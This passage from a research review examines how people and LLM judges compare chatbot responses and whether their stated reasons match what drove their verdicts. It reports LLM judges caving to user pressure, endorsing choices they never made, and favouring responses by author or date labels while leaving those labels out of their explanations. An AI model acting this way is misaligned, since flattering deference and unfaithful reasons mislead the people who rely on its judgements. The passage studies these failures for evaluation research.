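| Models compared | Evaluators | Standard | Fixed responses | Adapted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | people | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| | LLM judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
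| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | people | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| | LLM judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | people | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| | LLM judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

Malaviya and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with GPT-4o, which lost to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the standard setting but won easily in the adapted one. There, the models as well as the evaluators were given the context, and the models wrote new responses. GPT-4o may have won because it was better at following the user's requirements, so its win doesn't show whether evaluators changed their criteria.

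In the middle setting, the models still responded without context, so any change in the verdicts has to come from the evaluators. The LLM judges' preferred model changed in all three pairs, though Claude and Llama were nearly tied to begin with. People's preferred model didn't change in any pair. They switched to GPT-4o and Gemma when the models adapted their responses, which suggests people were reacting mainly to better responses.

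The human results are imprecise because the percentages imply only 80 to 93 comparisons with a majority verdict in each setting. The change in GPT-4o's share of human wins between the first two settings has a margin of error of about 15 points. Its share among LLM judges rose by nearly 15 points, so the human data can barely rule out an equally large change among people.

The instructions may explain why LLM judges reacted more strongly. With context, they had to choose the response that met more of the requirements. If one response met six and the other five, they had to choose the first, while a person might reasonably call a tie. Consistent with this explanation, ties fell from 6–8% of the LLM judges' verdicts to less than 1%, but rose among people in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues similarly suggest that explicit checks lead LLM judges to magnify small differences. The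 reversals may therefore reflect the counting rule as much as any new understanding of the user.

Relevance is a content criterion that can depend on the user. In a further analysis, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context, and then had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant each response was to different users. The ratings tended to be higher for users with a basic understanding of the topic than for experts. They also tended to be higher for people from Western cultures, people on middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. When people rated the responses to 75 queries, their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, so the finding about income is the least certain. An evaluator who calls a response "relevant" without knowing the user may have in mind the same typical user that the response suits best.

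### Newer judges with a user in mind

The judges in that experiment date from 2024. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) used newer judges in *From Feelings to Metrics*, a study of "vibe-testing", in which people try out models on their own tasks. They first surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical, about the criteria they use to judge responses. Correctness was the most common answer (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and workflow fit (41%). Workflow fit means how well a response suits the way the person works, so an evaluator can't judge it without knowing something about the user.

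The researchers then automated the process for coding problems. A model turned a short description, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile with a list of the qualities this user would care about. LLM judges compared two responses on each quality from the user's point of view, and gave a reason and a confidence score. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won against two other models, first with the original problems and then with the problems rewritten to suit the user.

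| User profile | Against GPT-OSS-20B, original | Against GPT-OSS-20B, rewritten | Against GPT-4o, original | Against GPT-4o, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 77% | 9% | 94% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 55% | 16% | 77% |
| Researcher | 8% | 43% | 63% | 97% |
| Advanced | 91% | 58% | 88% | 82% |

The original problems don't mention the user, so the large differences between rows come from what the judges knew about the user. Against GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for beginners and 91% for advanced users. Weighting all four profiles equally would give it a win rate of 26%, and a developer who saw only that figure wouldn't learn that advanced users were expected to prefer it. Neutral rewrites gave almost the same results as the originals, so rewording alone doesn't explain why the other rewrites changed the winner so often.

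These judges are far more sensitive to context than people were in the earlier experiment, and probably too sensitive. Real beginners are unlikely to agree 97% of the time about which program they prefer. The judges may have been applying a stereotype, such as that beginners always want more explanation. As in the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, they received criteria along with the description of the user, so the results don't show what they would have done with the description alone. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were also among the judges comparing their own outputs. This may have affected the win rates, but it is less likely to explain the differences between profiles.

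The results for search are quite different. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), LLM judges took on various roles and rated how relevant documents were to a query. Most models' ratings stayed close to those from a standard prompt with no role, and the roles didn't consistently improve agreement with human ratings. This may be because judging whether a document answers a query leaves less room for personal preference than choosing between two programs, or because the roles didn't come with a list of the user's priorities.

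An evaluator can also cite the user's context and be wrong about it. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether LLM evaluators notice when a response uses too little or too much of what is known about the user. On a shared set of 100 scenarios, both human annotators recognised 94.4% of the responses that used too little, while the best LLM evaluator recognised 63.9%. The LLM evaluators judged 26.6% of such responses to have used too much. Someone coding the evaluators' reasons would still record this mistaken complaint as a reason about context adherence.

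Some evaluators in *PersEvalBench* also reported too many faults, while others missed too many. Two LLM judges with the same context could therefore cite context adherence at very different rates only because one is quicker to find fault.

### Experts and models in the role of experts

Evaluators draw on their own expertise as well as what they know about the user when they judge a response. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare responses to 25 prompts in their own field, and had LLM judges compare the same responses. The experts and the LLM judges preferred the same response 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, when guessing would give about 50%.

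The experts and judges also compared the responses on specific aspects, which differed between the two fields. Dietitians chose which response discussed allergens more accurately. Psychologists chose which showed empathy more consistently and appropriately, and which was more positive and encouraging. Szymanski and colleagues put both psychology questions under "professional standards".

This fits poorly with a codebook that treats tone as a surface criterion. An encouraging tone may be much of what makes a response useful to a person in distress, but it adds little to a recipe. Under the editor test, tone still belongs to the surface family. But if context makes tone a professional requirement, evaluators may cite fewer surface reasons without caring less about tone.

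Telling an LLM judge to act as an expert is a common shortcut, which Szymanski and colleagues also tried. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that an expert persona can partly reduce the gap between LLM judges and experts. It describes experts as valuing accurate, up-to-date, evidence-based content in concise, precise language. LLM judges often give long explanations with general reasoning and little expert detail. Lay people tend to agree with LLM judges on specialist questions more often than experts do.

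Concision is a surface criterion, so on this account experts care about presentation too. This complicates the idea that evaluators move from surface criteria to content criteria as they learn more about a subject. An expert may cite both concision and accuracy, and a beginner may ask for more detail, which is a content criterion.

Giving an LLM judge a persona may change its choices without making its reasons more like a person's. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences and reasons with those of LLMs simulating them. More detailed personas didn't systematically make the simulated preferences more accurate, and the LLMs' reasons differed from people's whether or not their choices matched. The study covered visual design, so its findings may not carry over to comparisons of chatbot responses.

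People in that study usually wrote about how useful or enjoyable the whole design seemed and rarely focused on a single visual element. Many of the LLMs' justifications read like impersonal guidelines, such as a suggestion to make the design more accessible to non-native speakers, and some of the models' suggestions made no sense.

Models can also write persona-based reasons for choosing or rejecting a response. In *PALMs*, Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the preferences of people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. For each response in a comparison from the Community Alignment dataset, they gave a language model the evaluator's demographic details, the query, the response, and whether the evaluator had chosen or rejected it. The model then explained the decision in terms of the evaluator's personality, culture, values, moral intuitions and beliefs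 about the world.

Models trained with the explanations matched survey data from the five countries 8.59% better, on average, than the best alternative. But Dey and colleagues describe the explanations as plausible accounts of the choice and don't claim they reveal what the evaluator was thinking. They also kept the models from learning to reproduce the explanations word for word, because several explanations could be equally plausible for the same choice. An LLM judge's remark that a response "suits a cautious older user" is therefore weak evidence that the user's age or caution affected the verdict.

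Community Alignment would allow a more direct test, because many of its evaluators explained their choices in their own words. A researcher could code those explanations and the model's explanations of the same choices using one codebook. If the model cited culture or personal values much more often than the evaluators did, it would be attributing some criteria to them that they didn't use, or at least rarely state.

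## Which features of responses predict the verdicts

Researchers can estimate which criteria influence verdicts without asking evaluators for anything beyond the verdicts themselves. They collect thousands of verdicts, measure how the two responses in each pair differ, and look for differences that correlate with winning. Cao and colleagues estimated weights for LLM judges this way, but they relied on the judges' own comparisons of qualities such as clarity. A program can count features such as length and the number of bullet points, so measuring them requires no judgement.

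### The logistic model

The usual model adds a measured difference to the difference in quality:

P(A preferred) = σ(q_A − q_B + w × d)

Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two responses, d is the difference between them in a feature, and w is the weight of that feature. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) again turns the total into a probability.

Suppose Response A has 300 words and Response B has 100. One common measure of the length difference divides it by the combined length, so d = (300 − 100) / (300 + 100) = 0.5. Suppose also that Response B is slightly better, with q_A − q_B = −0.2, and that the weight of length is 0.8. Adding the quality difference to the weighted length difference gives −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, so A's chance of winning is σ(0.2), or 55%. If the responses had been equally long, it would have been σ(−0.2), or 45%.

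Usually, q is a single score for the AI model that wrote the response. Software finds the scores and weights that best fit the verdicts. The software can separate quality from length because each model writes longer responses to some queries than to others. If one model always wrote three times as much as its rivals, it would be impossible to tell from the data whether it won through quality or length.

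Evaluators can produce a length weight of 0.8 without liking long responses. Suppose they care only about completeness, with a weight of 1, and each unit of d brings 0.8 units of completeness on average. If the statistical model omits completeness, it will give length a weight of about 0.8. Evaluators who never read the responses and picked the longer one too often could produce the same weight. The quality scores don't solve this problem, because they describe a language model's average quality and not how complete its answer to a particular query is.

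### Style adjustment on public leaderboards

Just before it began adjusting for style in 2024, Chatbot Arena ranked models with the Bradley-Terry model, which is the formula above without the feature term. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran the site, added four features: length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. It fitted the model three times.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
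|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS rescaled the features so that their weights are comparable. Assuming the unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose response is one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival's wins 56% of the time. A model whose response has one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time.

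Adding length to the model reduces the weight on lists by nearly three quarters. Voters who seemed to like lists were mostly choosing longer responses, which tend to contain more of them. Length may itself be a proxy for something else. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

The adjustment dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. If longer responses are also more complete, the adjustment removes some of the credit for completeness too, so the adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance and could place a thorough model too low.

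In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features, using an LLM to classify each response's tone. Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238, followed by negative tone, at −0.043. In the raw results, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative responses also beat negative ones 65% of the time.

The published examples suggest one reason for that odd result. The response labelled "very negative" correctly says that Egypt has never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and calls the question nonsense. The response labelled "negative" lectures the user about an unnecessary word in a riddle and then gets the answer wrong. Two examples can't explain thousands of votes, but they show how a tone label can pick up differences in content.

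The site, now called Arena, still adjusts for style, according to its *FAQ*. But Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the plain model in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it had inserted into ordinary chats. These votes favoured the response on the left and models from the same developer as the model the user had already been talking to, so Arena added a term for each bias. A rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

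Position and loading time aren't qualities of a response at all, so a codebook made up of response criteria has no label for them.

Surface features predict individual votes only modestly. In *chatbot arena analysis*, the blogger ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena comparisons from 11 features, including word count, bullet points and hedging, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, which means a 65.6% chance of ranking a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect prediction 100%.

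### Confident wording and missed errors

Some features of a response, such as factual errors, take judgement to identify. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked 900 responses for ten kinds of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same responses from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score.

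Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had no weight, but each occurred in under 1% of responses, so there was very little data for estimating their effects.

The low weight for factual errors could mean that the raters didn't mind them or didn't notice them. A second experiment suggests that not noticing was at least part of the reason. Hosking and colleagues instructed models to respond authoritatively or hesitantly, and checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the authoritative responses. They also thought hesitant responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The hesitant responses tended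 to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may sound more assured. The estimates of true error rates also come from researchers testing their own hypothesis.

If the finding is right, it complicates the coding of justifications. An evaluator who writes "Response A is accurate" about a confident but mistaken response probably believes it, and that belief may well have decided the verdict. A coder would be right to record correctness, a content criterion, even though the belief came partly from the response's tone, a surface feature.

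The models in that study are now very old, and correctness plays a larger role in later work, at least in reasoning tasks. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) examined step-by-step answers to 1,367 maths and logic questions from Arena and 80 questions from MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons. Three LLMs scored the answers on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a sample. The researchers then trained a model to predict people's preferences from these scores and used SHAP to estimate how much each quality contributed to each prediction. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

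Plausibility here means sounding right "regardless of truth", so voters seem to have rewarded this as well as correctness. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Hosking and colleagues used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, where a rater may have to look up a fact, while a voter can often check a short calculation on the spot.

The results also depend on which model scores the features. On MT-Bench, conciseness counted in an answer's favour when Gemini scored the features but against it when GPT-4o did. In the Arena data, conciseness counted against an answer with Gemini's scores. An LLM may also overrate the correctness of confident answers, in which case some of the apparent effect of correctness is due to tone.

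### Summaries rated by people and by GPT

In *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025) used the same approach to compare people with LLM judges. They took summaries that people and several GPT models had rated for relevance and coherence, and correlated the ratings with word counts, readability scores and measures of how predictable the text was.

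The feature that tracked both groups' ratings most closely was conditional perplexity. This measures how surprising the words of a summary, s₁ to s_n, are to a language model that has just read the source text:

conditional perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(sᵢ | source, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

Low conditional perplexity means that the model assigned a high probability to those words. Nobody would cite this in a justification, and the correlation doesn't mean that any evaluator calculates it. A summary that sticks to its source and reads smoothly will probably have a low value, so the measure combines a content criterion with a surface one.

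People's ratings of relevance correlated with features of individual words, such as the number of difficult words, while their ratings of coherence correlated with sentence-level readability formulas. GPT ratings of relevance and coherence correlated about equally with word-level features. People may therefore have distinguished the two criteria more than the GPT models did, although these are simple correlations, taken one feature at a time.

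Sadeghi and colleagues then added a hint to the prompt, listing the metrics that best tracked human ratings, such as entropy and syllable counts. Agreement with people rose slightly in most cases. For GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation went from 0.26 to 0.32 for coherence and stayed at 0.34 for relevance. Such a small gain is weak evidence that a judge with this prompt uses entropy to decide, though it might well cite entropy in its reasons.

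### Stories that divided people but not the LLM judge

People and an LLM judge differed far more over fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by models with and without training to reason before they answer. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs and chose the better story in each. The LLM judge combined several configurations of Llama and Qwen models. It rated each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average won.

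| Reasoning model and its rival | People chose the reasoning model | LLM judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The scoring method exaggerates the difference between the judge and people. The judge scored DeepSeek-R1 only 0.21 points higher on average on the five-point scale, but any lead counts as a full win. Seven people who all slightly preferred the same story would still split their votes. The scoring method can't explain the whole difference, though, because people leaned towards DeepSeek-V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. People's preference for V3 was small enough to be chance, but the judge's rate of choosing R1 was still far above the plausible range for people's rate.

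Responses with shorter sentences tended to do better with both the LLM judge and human evaluators. The correlation between average sentence length and the judge's engagement score was −0.70. With people, the reasoning model did better in pairs where its sentences were shorter than the other model's (a correlation of −0.59). GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, so sentence length may explain part of its success. It can't explain why the judge preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, because their sentences were almost the same length.

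The researchers also considered whether the judge favoured familiar text. This is unlikely, because the reasoning model's story was less predictable in all 60 pairs, as measured by one of the judge's own models.

Across all 60 pairs, longer stories did worse with people (−0.34), but within the GPT pairs and within the DeepSeek pairs, the relationship was weakly positive. The overall figure is negative because DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than its rival and did badly, while GPT-5 wrote less than its rival and did well. A regression without separate quality scores for the models could therefore make it look as if readers dislike longer stories.

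The researchers also fitted a logistic model for each reader to see how well their choices on the five qualities predicted their overall choice. Two readers relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave substantial weight to most of the qualities. Consistent with this, the written comments showed that readers who disagreed had often noticed the same things but ranked them differently, for example by putting clarity above emotional immediacy.

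This is some evidence that people can report their priorities, though 60 verdicts per reader are few for estimating five weights. The analysis also couldn't detect a surface feature that influenced verdicts through one of the five qualities. If short sentences made a story feel more engaging, the analysis would assign their effect to engagement, and the reader would sincerely write that the story was engaging.

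### Features that nobody listed in advance

All these studies could find only the features the researchers had thought to measure. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead extracted the features from the data with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each pair of responses using a few features from a large set. A language model then named the features, and a regression showed which ones predict the verdicts.

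*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies much the same method to LLM judges. For each feature, GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs in which the feature is strongest and describes the difference between the responses. GPT-5-mini then looks at 100 other pairs in which the feature is strong and picks the response that fits the description better. The description passes if these picks match the feature significantly more often than chance.

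That test is fairly easy to pass. With 30 features to test, a description would pass a simple coin-flip test if about two thirds of the picks were right, even if it were wrong for the other third of the strongest examples. Both the naming and the checking also depend on language models, which may interpret words like "substantive" the same way.

Across seven datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a few readable features account for most of what is predictable about people's preferences. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. This pattern fits the large weight of refusals in the 2023 study. It would be hard to discover from justifications, since few people would write that they preferred a response because it was toxic. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful Arena examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

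The method also separates the preferences that a dataset can measure, given how its responses differ, from the ones its evaluators express.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) builds a set of 50 plain-language features, fits a linear model to them, and reports the weights for two datasets. In HH-RLHF, which contains comparisons of chatbot responses, educational content had the largest positive weight (0.283), followed by a structure with clear, distinct sections. In SHP, which comes from Reddit, a playful tone counted in a response's favour (0.159) and minimal detail counted against it (−0.172). Weights fitted to one group of evaluators may therefore predict another group's verdicts poorly.

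Automatically discovering features doesn't show which of them are superficial. One feature description in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* contrasts a "context-specific, substantive reply" with a "brief generic refusal". This feature combines relevance, level of detail, length and refusal, so if it predicts a judge's verdicts, any of the four could be responsible.

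### When length predicts verdicts but few people mention it

Length has a large weight in Arena's results, while only 5.9% of the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference cite a "stylistic" factor. These figures don't establish a gap between the criteria evaluators use and the ones they state, because the 5.9% doesn't include length and the two figures describe different people. A fair comparison needs verdicts and justifications from the same evaluators. If length still predicted their verdicts much better than their reasons suggested, the gap could have several explanations.

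Some evaluators may know that length swayed them and leave it out of their stated reasons. This is most likely where the rules discourage judging by length. HelpSteer3-Preference's guidelines, for example, told evaluators not to let length directly affect most judgements, so a paid worker who ignored that rule would have a motive to cite something else. Arena's voters had no such rule. A regression can't show that an LLM judge concealed the influence of length, because it uses only the responses and the verdicts, not what the model computed when it wrote its reasons.

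Other evaluators may not know what influenced their verdicts. The crowdworkers who trusted assertive responses probably did not realise that tone had swayed them, and Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking annotators to explain their scores would fully reveal such biases. A longer response could similarly look better researched than it is, and the evaluator would then write "more thorough" in good faith.

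But the longer response may be more thorough. In that case the evaluator has correctly named the criterion behind the verdict, and length predicts the verdict only because thorough answers take more words. I expect this explains a good part of the Arena weight, since many questions need more than a short answer, but the published regressions can't show how much.

Adding completeness to the logistic model would help separate the effect of length from that of content. If the weight of length fell from 0.8 to 0.1, most of its apparent influence would be due to content. But the measure of completeness would have to be independent of length, and ordinary ratings may not be. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response written for a different query, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual as well as less relevant, even though their instructions told them to judge facts in absolute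 terms. Their poor overall impression had apparently lowered their ratings of factuality. It would be safer to count how many facts from a list written beforehand each response includes.

Researchers could test whether evaluators report the influence of length by estimating the weight each person gives to it and comparing that with how often the person mentions it. Community Alignment contains both verdicts and written explanations, and Movva and colleagues have already used it to estimate evaluator-specific weights for subjective features. The comparison has to cover many verdicts per person, because people are more likely to mention length when it favours the response they chose. Someone who consistently picked the longer of two equally complete responses and never mentioned length would be leaving out a criterion that affected their verdicts, but the verdicts and justifications would not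 show whether they were hiding it or had never noticed it.

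## Experiments on whether the stated reasons decided the verdict

A regression can show that longer responses tend to win, but not whether an evaluator who credits a "clear explanation" has given the real reason. To test that, researchers need to know something about the choice that the evaluator doesn't. Wu traces this kind of experiment to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who in 1977 described people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they cited nonexistent differences between the stockings.

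A false reason is easy to spot when the options are identical, but AI responses differ in many ways, so "it is more detailed" can be true of the winning response without having affected the verdict. Petter Johansson and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2005 experiment. They asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and asked for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In a later survey on moral attitudes, people caught between a third and a half of the swaps, so they may be harder to fool about things they care about.

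### Fifty evaluators and a swapped response

Wu used the same trick on people comparing AI responses. Fifty crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF and explained half of their choices. For four of the 20 pairs, the page where they wrote their explanation showed the response they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

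The participants objected in 18 of the 200 trials with a swap. Wu then used LLMs to trace each justification to one of the two responses and checked the results by hand.

| What the justification described | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
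| The swapped-in response | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications in the third row are the clearest evidence of invented reasons. The response the participant had chosen contained no list of steps, so a list cannot have been the reason for choosing it. Another participant was asked why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a response about the planet Venus. The participant then praised the swapped-in response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. A coder would record that reason as correctness, so people can invent reasons about content as well as about surface features.

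More justifications described the original choice than the swapped-in response, even though only the swapped-in response was on the screen. The participants who described their original choice missed the swap, or at least didn't object to it, but they didn't make up a reason to fit it. They had probably formed a reason before the page asked for one, though that reason may not have decided their verdict.

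The vague justifications could apply to either response. One of them, "Gives sufficient information required", would count as completeness under most codebooks, although nothing in it is specific to the response the participant chose.

The 9% figure probably understates how often people noticed that something was wrong. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote, unprompted, that the response was the wrong one. Nine people who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have assumed the site had a glitch and typed something to continue. The 18 objections came from 11 people, so another group of 50 might give a noticeably different figure.

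Many participants may also have had weak preferences or read carelessly. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wu notes that professional annotation sites often keep both responses on screen, which would make a swap much easier to catch.

The experiment shows that people can make up reasons afterwards that look like ordinary ones. The justifications on undetected swaps were about as long as those on ordinary trials and took about as long to write. But this doesn't mean that the reasons on ordinary trials are false. Suppose Tom chooses the coffee response with the blood pressure warning, and the next page presents the other response as his choice. If he praises its clear daily limit, he has invented that reason, but the warning may still be why he made his original choice.

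### Crediting an LLM judge with the wrong choice

Wu also tested fifteen LLM judges on 200 pairs. Each judge chose a response and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the judge that it had chosen the other response, and asked what made that one stronger. Nine judges accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When thanked for preferring Response A, it praised the same response as focused and clear.

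In another version, the judges gave only a letter at first, so the conversation contained no earlier reasoning. Four of the fifteen judges then accepted the error significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1 rose the most, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu's abstract describes a surge to over 50% without saying that this was a single model. One judge accepted the error less often, and six still caught it nearly every time.

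Wu concludes that some judges only compared the new message with their earlier text, while others went back to the responses. Deference could also explain why a judge goes along with a swap. A person in the swap experiment has to remember the original choice, but an LLM judge's answer stays in the conversation, even when it is only a letter. A judge that goes along may just be answering the question it was asked. Open pressure had a far greater effect. When the user said the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median judge gave way in 91.4% of trials.

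These results show that LLM judges can produce reasons for either response on request, but they are little evidence about whether a judge's original reasons decided its original verdict. Wu also reports that judges went along more often when their first preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak solely because it disagreed with the human label.

### Changing a label and leaving the texts alone

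Researchers can look for the criteria that affected a verdict by changing only a label on the response, such as its date or author. If the verdict changes, the label affected it, and the justification should mention the label.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that LLM judges favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). They also favoured responses attributed to a human over those attributed to an LLM, and those attributed to an LLM over those from an unknown source. The judges never mentioned these labels in their justifications. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same preferences, and judges again almost never acknowledged the labels, so an audit that relied on their written reasons would miss most of the bias.

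Judges may be more open about a cue when it sounds like a good reason. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that chose answers with citations consistently described those answers as better supported or easier to verify. The researchers don't treat this as proof that the citations caused the verdicts. When the judges had to put correctness first, the preference almost disappeared. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 2 of 400 comparisons and called the rest ties, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek called all 400 comparisons ties.

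### Three procedures for writing reasons

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether the way a judge has to write its reasons makes it less susceptible to such cues. Their judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, the same model had written both summaries of a document, using different wording to express the same meaning. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that copies sentences from the source.

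In the direct procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second procedure added a list of criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, "Proof-Before-Preference", the judge wrote notes on each criterion and quoted passages to support them before giving a verdict. It could not change the notes afterwards, and it had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

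The table shows how often each judge chose the summary with the "LLM" label, first with the label hidden and then with it visible. Each figure covers about 1,000 pairs.

| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria listed | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
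| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

The low figures in the last column are mostly due to ties. Judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties with the evidence-first procedure and none with the direct procedure. Ties were usually the right answer, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that always called a tie would look perfectly robust in this test, so the results don't show that the evidence-first procedure picks the right winner when one summary is better.

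A habit of calling ties can't be the whole explanation. Judges with a list of criteria also called most pairs ties when the labels were hidden, but they changed most of those verdicts once they saw the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues also swapped the labels, but those results are hard to use. For the direct procedure, the main text reports almost no movement towards the swapped labels, while the appendix describes strong anchoring.

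In two further tests, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more assertive tone without changing the facts. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| | Direct verdict | Criteria listed | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4 to 11 points | 9 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
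| Shift towards the assertive summary | 4 to 11 points | 8 to 14 points | 0 to 2 points |
| Explanations that echoed the assertive tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to both changes, and putting evidence first made them less susceptible. The list may have had this effect because it gave judges acceptable terms for what they were responding to, such as "completeness" for padding. However, the list also included conciseness, which should have counted against the padding.

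The paper describes a criteria procedure in which the evaluator reasons through each criterion before deciding, but the printed prompt requires the verdict before the explanation. This criteria prompt differs from the direct prompt mainly in naming the four criteria, so the result is better evidence about naming criteria than about reasoning with them.

The judges' explanations reflected the padding far more often than the padding changed their verdicts. A judge can therefore call a response "more detailed" because of the extra text, even when it would have made the same choice without that text. By contrast, the labels in *The Silent Judge* changed verdicts without appearing in the stated reasons.

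These are small, old models, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Stronger judges may be harder to sway.

### Explanation-drift figures that are hard to believe

Tapwal and colleagues also measured how much a judge's explanation changed when the labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared the two embeddings:

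drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Drift therefore runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated texts should score about 0.5.

The reported drift is 0.75 to 0.81 for every judge. Under this formula, the explanations would have a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62, lower than that of two texts on unrelated subjects. That is implausible for two short explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, because even a thorough rewrite would normally have a clearly positive similarity to the original.

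In the padding and tone tests, the same measure ranges from 0.08 to 0.28, which corresponds to believable similarities of 0.84 to 0.44. The higher figures probably come from a different formula or a calculation error, so they shouldn't count as evidence that judges heavily rewrite their reasons when labels change.

### The same passage with a different author

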